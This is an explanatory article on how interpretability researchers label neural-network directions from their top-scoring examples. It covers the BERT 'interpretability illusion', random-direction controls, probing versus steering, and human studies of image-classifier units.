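# How people name what a learned axis encodes from its most extreme examples

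## Learned axes, scores and extreme examples

Researchers name an axis from its extreme examples to work out what a machine-learning model has learned to distinguish. A neural network, the kind of model behind current chatbots and image classifiers, converts each input into long lists of numbers. Researchers can find directions through those numbers along which inputs differ, but the mathematics used to find a direction doesn't name it. So they order many inputs along the direction, look at the ones at the ends, and ask what sets them apart. The answer, usually a word or short phrase, becomes the direction's label. This method is still the default in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained models. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, writing for the AI company Anthropic in 2026, described looking at the top examples as the standard way to characterise one common type of learned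 direction, the sparse autoencoder feature explained below.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A network processes an input in layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers that one layer computes for an input are that input's activation at that layer. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, each word or word fragment has an activation of 4,096 numbers at every layer.

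A neuron is a single coordinate of the activation. It is the obvious thing to study because it is already part of the network, and researchers can run many inputs through the model to see which ones make that coordinate large. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When researchers generated images to activate this neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no evident property in common.

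The usual explanation is superposition. A network may represent more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several properties. This only works if most properties are absent from most inputs, because otherwise the properties would constantly interfere.

If properties are spread over neurons, it makes sense to look for mixtures. A direction is a weighted mix of coordinates, and the weights themselves form a vector, v. The score of an input x on the axis v is the dot product of v with the activation h(x). Multiply each coordinate by its weight and add up the results:

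score(x) = v · h(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + vₙhₙ(x)

A neuron is an axis with one weight of 1 and all the others 0. Doubling every weight doubles every score but keeps the inputs in the same order. Flipping the sign of every weight reverses the order, so for many axes the choice of which end to call the top is arbitrary.

### Four ways to learn an axis

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs only a set of activations. It subtracts their mean and finds the direction along which they have the greatest variance. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. The result depends heavily on what varies in the data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran PCA on a language model's activations for simple statements about which country a city is in. The top two components separated true statements from false ones, although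 PCA used no truth labels. The researchers had built their datasets to vary in little besides truth. When they took the activation at the last word of each statement instead of at the punctuation after it, the top components sometimes tracked that word, with a cluster for statements ending in "China" whether or not they were true.

A linear probe is trained on labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false. The usual method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two groups. The researcher has a name for the axis in mind from the start, but the extreme examples are still useful for checking it, because a probe uses anything in the activations that correlates with the labels. Marks and Tegmark note that some earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not", which suggests that those probes had found something that only correlated with truth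 in their training data.

An even simpler axis is the difference between two group means, v = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average activations of each group. Unlike a probe, it ignores how widely the activations spread within each group. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two approaches through a continuous family of axes, v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance within the groups and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives an axis that corrects strongly for the spread, as a good classifier does. As λ grows, the axis turns towards the difference of means. That difference can also lie close to a principal component. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded activations from three language models playing hundreds of characters. They computed the first principal component and the difference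 between the models' default manner and the average character. The cosine similarity of the two axes (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields thousands of axes at once. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation h from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained on small language models, the computation is

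f = ReLU(Mh + b),  ĥ = Mᵀf

and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

Each row of the matrix M is one direction, or feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises using many features at once, and α sets the balance between them. If the dictionary has more entries than the activation has coordinates, superposed properties can in principle each get their own entry. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for one small model. They penalised the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths, and aimed for 80 or 160 active at a time. An input's score on an SAE feature is the feature's strength fᵢ, which is never negative and is zero for most inputs. Such an axis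 therefore has extreme examples only at its top end, whereas a principal component has them at both ends.

### From an axis to a label

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that pull apart the information in a language model's activations, notes that neither PCA nor a sparse autoencoder produces features with obvious meanings. Somebody has to supply the meaning. A researcher could check each axis against a fixed list of concepts, but as Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out, a fixed list may miss whatever the model has learned that nobody thought to include. A person who looks at examples can notice something unexpected. That is the main reason to ask people, although language models now often write the labels in their place. The procedure runs as follows:

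1. Choose a probe dataset, the collection of inputs from which the examples will come.
2. Run the model on every input and compute its score on the axis.
3. Sort the inputs by score.
4. Show a person the extreme examples, from one end or both.
5. Ask for a label.
6. Test the label on inputs that played no part in writing it. Somebody who knows only the label predicts which of them will score high, and a comparison with the real scores shows how good the prediction was. This is a held-out test.

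The choice of dataset can change what an axis appears to encode, as researchers found with a neuron in the language model BERT. People may also stop once they have a label for the axis, because the label usually looks convincing.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and a learning procedure has returned the axis v = (0.8, 0.6). The probe dataset is six invented sentences, sorted here by score.

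| Sentence | Activation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop the onions finely. | (4, 3) | 3.2 + 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Stir the soup slowly. | (3, 3) | 2.4 + 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Bake the bread until brown. | (4, 1) | 3.2 + 0.6 | 3.8 |
| The train was late again. | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Our cat slept all day. | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rain fell on the harbour. | (−2, 1) | −1.6 + 0.6 | −1.0 |

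Someone who sees the top three sentences might well label the axis "cooking", and someone else might label it "instructions". Both labels are true of all three top sentences and none of the bottom three, so studying these six further cannot settle which label is right. The overlap is realistic, because people tend to write recipes as instructions.

Two new sentences can decide between "cooking" and "instructions". "Lock the back door" is an instruction unrelated to cooking. If its activation is (4, 2), it scores 3.2 + 1.2 = 4.4, among the highest. "The soup was too salty" is about food but isn't an instruction. If its activation is (0, 2), it scores 1.2, below the sentence about the late train. These scores rule out "cooking" and fit "instructions". They also fit "sentences that begin with a verb", which would need another test sentence, such as "Did the parcel arrive?" A held-out test eliminates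 only the rival labels that somebody thought of, or that the new inputs happen to separate.

### Three claims a label can make

Someone who labels an axis "instructions" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the examples shown are instructions. A stronger claim is that other inputs will score high if they are instructions and low if they are not. The strongest is that the model uses the axis as a signal for instructions when it computes its output, so changing the score would change the output to match. Looking at extreme examples directly supports only the weakest claim.

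Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separates prediction into specificity (how likely the concept is to be present when the feature is active) and sensitivity (how likely the feature is to be active when the concept is present). Top examples give evidence about specificity, at least for strong activations. They give almost no evidence about sensitivity, because they never include the cases that the axis misses. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires mostly on apostrophes, and its top examples would suggest the label "apostrophes". Yet it does not fire on all apostrophes, and other features respond to the ones in words like "I'll" and "don't".

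The gap can be wide even for labels that seem well confirmed. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL whose machine-written labels had scored very well on an earlier test. They built new sentences, some containing phrases that the label covered and some containing text that made the neuron fire. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the phrases its label covered, and the label covered half of the text that made the neuron fire. They attribute the earlier high scores to sampling. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". The earlier test used ten texts, the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random ones will include it about 0.5% of the time,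 so the faulty label nearly always gets a perfect score.

Testing whether a model uses an axis requires an intervention. The most common is steering, in which researchers add a multiple of the axis to the activation while the model runs, h → h + av, and look for a change in the output. They can also remove a feature's contribution. When Cunningham and colleagues did this with the apostrophe feature, the model's prediction that "s" would come next fell the most, as expected if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's".

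An axis can predict well and still fail this kind of test. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted linear probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. They then gave the model a prompt about one person but replaced that person's score on the axis with another's, to see whether the predicted decade of birth would move towards the second person's. For an ordinary least-squares probe it did not. The squared error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no intervention at all. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, read the birth years less accurately but brought the error down to 7.1. The reason lies in the weight that regression gives to each principal direction of the data,

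w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with birth year, s² its variance, n the number of examples and λ the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a chance correlation. The three researchers measured reading accuracy on the same 8,000 names that they had used for fitting, so part of the ordinary probe's advantage may be overfitting. But they found the same split in a tiny model for which they could list every possible input up to a fixed length, which leaves sampling error no role.

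Sadeghi and Becker reached a compatible result by steering. Because steering harder has larger effects of every kind, they compared axes at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the axis that best detected the concept differed from the one that best steered towards it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The axes that steered best tended to be nearer the difference of means.

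*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the more direct warning about labels that come from top examples. One feature it examines, in Google's Gemma 2 models, fires on the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength had no noticeable effect, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Moderate steering with another feature produced fluent text about a girl whose hair was a mess. Yet none of the words that most activated that feature was "hair" or a variant of it, so a person who saw only its top examples would have had little reason to label it "hair".

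## One BERT neuron, three datasets, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 164,246 Quora questions through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They sorted the questions by the value of neuron 221 in the model's last layer. Near the top were questions about what particular songs mean, including "Angel" by Eric Clapton and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. From these questions alone, "song titles" would be a natural label for the neuron.

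The researchers then kept the same model and changed the probe dataset. In 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with dates. One described talks over a new football stadium in June 2006, and another described a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. That suggests the label "historical events", or perhaps "sentences that begin with a date". In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described characters taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat. The labels from the three datasets are unrelated, yet each would convince somebody who had seen only one dataset. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion.

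The study came out two years before Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models, and BERT is tiny by current standards. But the study is still the clearest demonstration of how the choice of probe dataset can produce a label, and it included a control that many later studies left out.

### What the annotators saw

The full study used 624,712 sentences, of which 203,736 came from a random sample of Wikipedia and the rest from the three corpora above. BERT adds a special token to the start of every input, and the researchers took the final-layer activation at that token, a vector of 768 numbers, as a summary of the sentence. They used the standard pretrained model without further training. They scored the sentences on individual neurons and on random directions in the same space.

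Two annotators, who seem to have been members of the team, judged each set of ten sentences, all from one corpus. The sentences were either the highest-scoring ones for a randomly chosen neuron, the highest-scoring ones for a random direction, or ten picked at random. The annotators knew the corpus but not which kind of set they were looking at. They recorded whether the sentences shared a property and which sentences had it. The property could be a topic, a phrase such as "coat of arms", or something structural, such as similar length.

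| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

The patterns ranged from military conflict and census data to flirtation and Windows 8. After merging annotations that meant the same thing, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have had one.

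### Why the random directions matter most

A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons. No training procedure selected it, and there is no reason to think the model uses it. Yet the ten sentences that scored highest on a random direction shared a pattern as often as the top ten for a neuron did, and the pattern covered just as many of the ten. So a clear pattern at the end of an axis doesn't show that the axis is special.

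The size of the problem follows from the rule for updating odds. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an axis is one that the model really uses or an arbitrary one. Finding a pattern multiplies the odds that the model uses it by

P(pattern | axis the model uses) / P(pattern | arbitrary axis)

With random directions as the control, the denominator is about 0.82. The numerator can't exceed 1, so a pattern can raise the odds only slightly, by a factor of at most 1.22. If the only control were random sentences, the ratio would be 0.80 to 0.14, and patterns at the ends of neurons would look nearly six times as common as chance. That comparison is correct, but it shows only that sorting by an axis brings similar sentences together, which almost any axis in BERT does.

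Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, draw the same conclusion for this setting and point out that the original study gave no confidence intervals. By a standard formula, the 95% interval is about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The gap between sorted and random sentences is therefore secure, but the equality of neurons and random directions is less certain, because these counts are compatible with a true difference of twenty percentage points either way. The results also varied by corpus. Annotators agreed on a pattern for all ten random directions in the Quora questions, but in the novels they agreed for only two of six random directions and three of six neurons.

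BERT's activations may still be meaningful despite this result. Under superposition, a neuron and a random direction would each overlap a little with many of the model's concepts, so neurons would match those concepts no better than other axes do. The labels also changed with the corpus, which is stronger evidence against trusting any of them.

### Separate corpora, similar neighbours and eager annotators

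Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three sources. One is that the corpora occupy different regions of the activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activation with high accuracy, and a two-dimensional map of the activations showed four distinct clusters. The top ten sentences from each corpus therefore come from different regions, even along the same axis.

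A made-up example with two coordinates shows how this affects labels. Suppose all questions have a large positive second coordinate, all sentences from novels have a large negative one, and each corpus contains three groups of similar sentences.

| Group | Corpus | Position | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of songs | Questions | (4, 5) | 4 | 1.6 |
| Programming | Questions | (1, 6) | 1 | 4.2 |
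| Travel | Questions | (0, 4) | 0 | 3.2 |
| Taking out objects | Novels | (4, −5) | 4 | −6.4 |
| Flirting | Novels | (1, −4) | 1 | −3.8 |
| Storms | Novels | (0, −6) | 0 | −4.8 |

The axis (1, 0) is a neuron. People will label it "songs" if they look only at questions and "taking out objects" if they look only at novels. The two groups of sentences behind these labels both score 4, although they are ten units apart. The arbitrarily chosen axis (−0.6, 0.8) gets equally tidy labels, "programming" in the questions and "flirting" in the novels. Each label describes the group of sentences that lies furthest along the axis in one corpus, and neither axis encodes any of these topics.

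Pooling the corpora might not reveal the conflict. On (−0.6, 0.8) every question outscores every sentence from a novel, so the top of the pooled list would show only programming. When the researchers compared pairs of corpora on every BERT neuron, the ranges of the top ten scores overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, one corpus's top ten all scored higher than the other's.

Separate regions explain why the patterns differ between corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain why patterns appear at all by local semantic coherence, meaning that sentences close together in BERT's activation space tend to resemble each other. If the top ten sentences for an axis happen to be neighbours, they will have something in common whatever the axis encodes.

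To test this, they took each top sentence and found its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus, with the dot product as the measure of closeness. They then compared two histograms. One held the dot products between the top sentence and its nearest neighbours, and the other held the dot products among the top sentences themselves. The locality score is the overlap between the two:

L = Σᵢ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σᵢ max(h₁(i), h₂(i))

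Here h₁(i) and h₂(i) are the numbers of values in the i-th bar of each histogram. The score is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with no overlap. For example, bars of height 1, 3 and 6 compared with bars of height 4, 4 and 2 give (1 + 3 + 2) / (4 + 4 + 6), or 0.43. A high score means the top sentences are about as close to each other as they are to their nearest neighbours, so they form a cluster.

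The average score was 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004). Directions with a pattern scored higher in all four corpora, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level in the two from Wikipedia. The researchers concluded that the patterns come mainly from local geometry. That seems too strong, because 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1 is very little overlap, even if low scores are expected with such sparse histograms. The test shows that sets with a pattern are more clustered than sets without one, but not how much of the pattern the clustering explains.

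Unusual sentences add to the illusion. In the Quora corpus, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. For several neurons, the top questions all contained nested quotation marks, as do the published song questions for neuron 221. That neuron may therefore seem to encode song titles partly because oddly punctuated questions end up at the extremes of many axes. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% of sentences, and also when they removed 10%.

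The remaining source is the annotators. One of the six found 23 patterns in 40 directions, a little under 0.6 per direction, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions, or 1.6 per direction. Some of this spread may come from the material, since they did not all judge the same sets. But pairs of annotators disagreed most about random sentences (38% of sets), where there was least to find. A readiness to see patterns helps explain why annotators found any in random sentences. It can't explain the jump from 14% to about 80%, since they didn't know which sets were random.

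### Concepts that hold everywhere, in one dataset, or only nearby

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might represent a concept such as mathematics. These help explain what a label would look like if it didn't depend on the corpus.

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
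- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. Elsewhere, moving along it has no such effect.
- A **local concept** has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no line through the space leads to steadily more of them.

People who label an axis from its extreme examples usually mean to claim that it encodes a global concept, but the examples would look much the same for any of the three kinds of concept.

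Word counts can roughly distinguish them. The researchers sorted each corpus by a neuron's score, cut it into five equal groups and counted how often a given word occurred in each. If the count rose or fell at every step, they called the word monotonic for that neuron. Five counts can come in 120 orders, two of them monotonic, so a word would be monotonic by chance about 1.7% of the time. They tested 915 words that were common in all four corpora on all 768 neurons, about 700,000 combinations.

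| Corpora in which the word was monotonic | Share of neuron–word pairs |
|---|---|
| One given corpus | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two given corpora | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three given corpora | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Most trends that appear in one corpus are absent from at least one other, as we would expect if they came from dataset-level concepts. The two corpora with the most trends in common (10.9%) both came from Wikipedia.

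The 1.9% of pairs whose trends hold in all four corpora look like real global directions. The best evidence is that their trends usually go in the same direction in every corpus. If the trends were unrelated, this would happen only one time in eight. Instead, the word's frequency rose in every corpus for 0.8% of all pairs and fell in every corpus for another 0.8%, together more than three-quarters of the 1.9%. The items with the most monotonic neurons were the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was". So the most consistent meanings across datasets were about punctuation and common verbs, which a person reading ten sentences about songs would be unlikely to suggest.

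Global concepts can also be invisible in the top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine an axis that mixes ten global concepts, in a corpus where each sentence expresses exactly one. The top ten sentences might include one for each concept, and an annotator would see no pattern. The five-group test avoids this problem because it uses the whole range of scores.

### How much weight the study can bear

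The sample was small. The totals of 25, 33 and 29 are sums across the four corpora, so they appear to count sets of sentences. If every neuron appeared once in each corpus, the 25 sets came from only about six neurons. The illusion is striking enough to be credible despite the small sample, but the average of 2.5 patterns per neuron is rough.

A bigger worry is that Bolukbasi and colleagues used the activation at BERT's special first token. BERT's developers trained this token to help predict whether one passage follows another, and without further training it may summarize a sentence poorly. Bolukbasi and colleagues defend the choice by noting that the token is the default in common software and groups similar sentences together. They also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and thought the illusion occurred there too. They did not test activations at individual words, which are the focus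 of most current work on language models.

The study also did not test any label on held-out sentences. It showed that people gave a neuron different labels in different corpora, but neuron 221 may be polysemantic, responding to song questions, dated events and people emptying their pockets, much as the image neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Testing this would take new sentences, such as song questions written in the style of Wikipedia. If those scored no higher than other Wikipedia sentences, "song titles" would be wrong even as one of several labels.

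Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, reached a compatible result without using a corpus. For each of 924 neurons, they computed the artificial input that would raise its value the most, whether or not that input matched a real word. These inputs produced an average value of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word, and weren't close to any word's vector. Inputs optimised for 250 to 450 neurons together did come close to words, which fits the idea that BERT represents words with large groups of neurons. The study is weaker evidence about what a neuron does in practice, because the artificial inputs lie in a part of the space that real words don't occupy.

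### Newer models and sparse autoencoders

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested parts of the illusion on newer models, mostly with language models in place of human annotators. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the original. In it, a language model labeled the same SAE features from their top examples in four corpora: two collections of general web text, Wikipedia, and computer code. Like neuron 221, one feature in Apertus-8B got a different label in each corpus: titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions with "by", and assembly-language code. But a feature in the smaller model Pythia-160M kept its theme, with labels that mentioned bacteria and diseases in the three text corpora and computer viruses in the code.

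Van der Ben and colleagues measured how similar each feature's labels were across corpora, on a scale where identical labels score 1. The averages were 0.84 for Pythia and 0.82 for Apertus, which they considered high. Yet the Apertus feature whose four labels have nothing in common scored 0.81, so the measure seems too coarse to distinguish a stable label from an illusory one. About half the features also had fewer than ten activating examples in a corpus, and some of the changed labels may rest on just a few. The study shows that the illusion can occur with SAE features, but not how often. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that labels also often fail when the same content appears in another language or script. Researchers have found that labels depend on the probe dataset in image models too.

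The random-direction control has had more varied results. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) went further and randomised the model's weights. Sparse autoencoders trained on these random language models produced features whose labels scored about as well as those from a trained model. A random model has learned no concepts, so the patterns must come from the text and from how the architecture carries similarities in the text into the activations.

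*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, the directions that rebuild the activation had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A language model wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 top examples, and another used the label to predict which of 100 texts would activate the feature. The restricted features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for ordinary features and 0.5 for guessing.

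This is less damaging than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component 0.6 times the length of the vector. In the model they used, Gemma 2 2B, activations have 2,304 coordinates and two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large learned component. The part of the autoencoder that determines when a feature is active was also free to train. A different version, which fixed that part at random values and learned only the threshold, is closer to the random directions in BERT. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Random directions can still yield features with labels that predict well, but much less often than trained ones.

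*SAE-Audit* (2026) uses SAE features to study a language model's predictions about clinical trials. It compares them with neurons and random directions, and the SAE features do better on its tests of naming. One of its measures, which checks whether a feature is active on passages written to match its name, can hide this difference. Neurons and random directions can do well on it because they are active on almost any text. When the passages matched the name of a different feature, neurons and random directions still scored 36% to 66%, while SAE features scored 2% to 4%. Top examples can't reveal this problem because they never include the unrelated text on which an axis is also active.

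## Testing whether people understand image features from their top images

The annotators in the BERT study only had to spot patterns. Since 2020, researchers who study image classifiers have used a harder test, in which volunteers look at images from the ends of an axis and then predict something about a new image. This is closer to a held-out test, and volunteers can often pass it without putting the pattern into words.

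### Picking one of two new images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task on which most of this work builds. The researchers used InceptionV1, the classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Such a classifier repeats the same calculation at many positions in an image, producing a grid of values, which the researchers averaged to get one score per image. Image researchers call this kind of axis a unit.

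In each trial, a volunteer saw nine of the lowest-scoring images for a unit on one side of the screen and nine of the highest-scoring on the other. Between them were two new images, one from each extreme, and the volunteer clicked on the one that seemed to belong with the high-scoring images. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers took the new images from the extremes to find out the most that people could learn from such a display.

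They compared photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with feature visualisations. These are synthetic images that a program makes by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the unit's score. The argument for synthetic images is that they should contain only what raises the score, while photographs contain other things too. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would show birds, and a viewer couldn't tell whether the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky raised the score.

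Photographs still helped people more than synthetic images did. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% with no reference images. In the second experiment, 23 people chose correctly in 91% of trials with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The 13 who had no expertise in neural networks did about as well as the experts.

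The photographs had one advantage, since the two new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural images. That is fair, but it leaves open whether synthetic images show more precisely what causes a high score. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering part of a top photograph with a square. They placed the square where it lowered the unit's score most in one version and least in the other, then asked people which version would score higher. People got about 67% right with synthetic images and almost the same with photographs. With no reference images, they still got 60%. So most of their success came from looking at the covered photograph, perhaps because they guessed that the unit responded to the main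 object.

Synthetic images are still an unreliable way to understand single neurons. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), different methods produce drastically different images, which often collapse into textures.

### Nine models and a harder test

Zimmermann and colleagues gave crowd workers the two-image task for units from nine image classifiers, ranging from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each model and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, whichever model the units came from. They did better with photographs than with synthetic images in every model where the researchers compared the two. People did no better on larger models or models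 trained on more data, and they did worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet.

An accuracy of 80% may overstate how well people understand most units, because the new images were so extreme. For two of the models, the researchers kept the same kind of reference images but took the new high-scoring image from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy fell steeply with photographs and almost to 50% with synthetic images.

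People had learned what the very top of the axis looks like but not much about the rest. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so nearly 13,000 score above the 99th percentile, and a volunteer has seen only nine of them. For the units that the researchers plotted, the scores tapered off smoothly with no second peak, so the less extreme images probably don't form a separate group with a different meaning.

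They may not even have needed an idea of what the unit encodes. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the volunteers with a program that measures how similar two images look. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity of an image q to a set of reference images E. Rearranged, the program's preference for the right answer is

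D = [s(q⁺, T) − s(q⁻, T)] + [s(q⁻, B) − s(q⁺, B)]

where q⁺ and q⁻ are the new high-scoring and low-scoring images, and T and B are the top and bottom reference images. A larger D means a higher probability of choosing correctly. The program's results correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units, close to the 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. Yet the program never forms a label. A person could also do well by matching images on their general appearance, without working out what the top images have in common.

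### The elimination shortcut

The second bracket in the formula doesn't involve the top images. If the bottom images and one of the new images show corn, the other new image must be the answer, even if the volunteer has no idea what the unit responds to. Three participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues said the bottom images were important to their decisions.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can score using this shortcut. They repeated the task for two of the nine models but replaced the top images with images from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give almost no information about the unit, so anyone who had relied on the top images should have dropped to 50%. People got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 (95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%, 62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3%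 to 55.9%, 46 participants).

The shortcut therefore helps more with one model than with the other, which makes raw accuracies hard to compare. In the nine-model study, accuracy was 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32 and reverses the ranking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it.

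But subtraction favours the model with the lower baseline, which has more room above it. Suppose instead that people understand the unit in a share k of trials and always get those right, and that in the remaining trials they do only as well as in the control, with accuracy b. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

This gives k = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32, which is a tie, so the reversal depends on the choice of correction. The control does show that the task can't rank these two models. The original gap was small anyway. Zimmermann and colleagues regarded a difference of ten points as large enough to matter in practice when they planned their study.

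### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They also switched from units to SAE features, because many units are polysemantic. Other studies support using learned axes. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the principal components of AlexNet, an early image classifier, are easier to interpret than its neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that tests on neurons can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others.

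The new tasks covered six vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each. ViT-S and ViT-B learned to classify labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. For each of 559 ImageNet images, the researchers selected the three SAE features that contributed most to that image's classification. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering 545 to 1,305 different features.

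Volunteers saw a feature's top nine images, a heatmap for each image showing where the feature fires, and one synthetic image. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the feature's strength changes.

In the first task, the volunteer clicked on the place in a new image where the feature should fire. Let p be the share of pixels in that image's heatmap that are no hotter than the clicked one, and let p_μ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The localizability score is

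s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p < p_μ
s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5. Suppose a feature fires in a small area, so that the mean heat is higher than the heat of 80% of the pixels. A click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the image then scores 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.1 / 0.2) = 0.75. If the heat were spread out and the mean were higher than only half the pixels, the same click would score 0.9.

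Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance for every feature, which is only roughly right. A random click lands below the mean with probability p_μ. Clicks below the mean score 0.25 on average and clicks above it score 0.75, so the expected score is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ. This is 0.5 for the spread-out feature but only 0.35 for the concentrated one. If anything, using 0.5 for every feature puts those that fire in small areas at a disadvantage.

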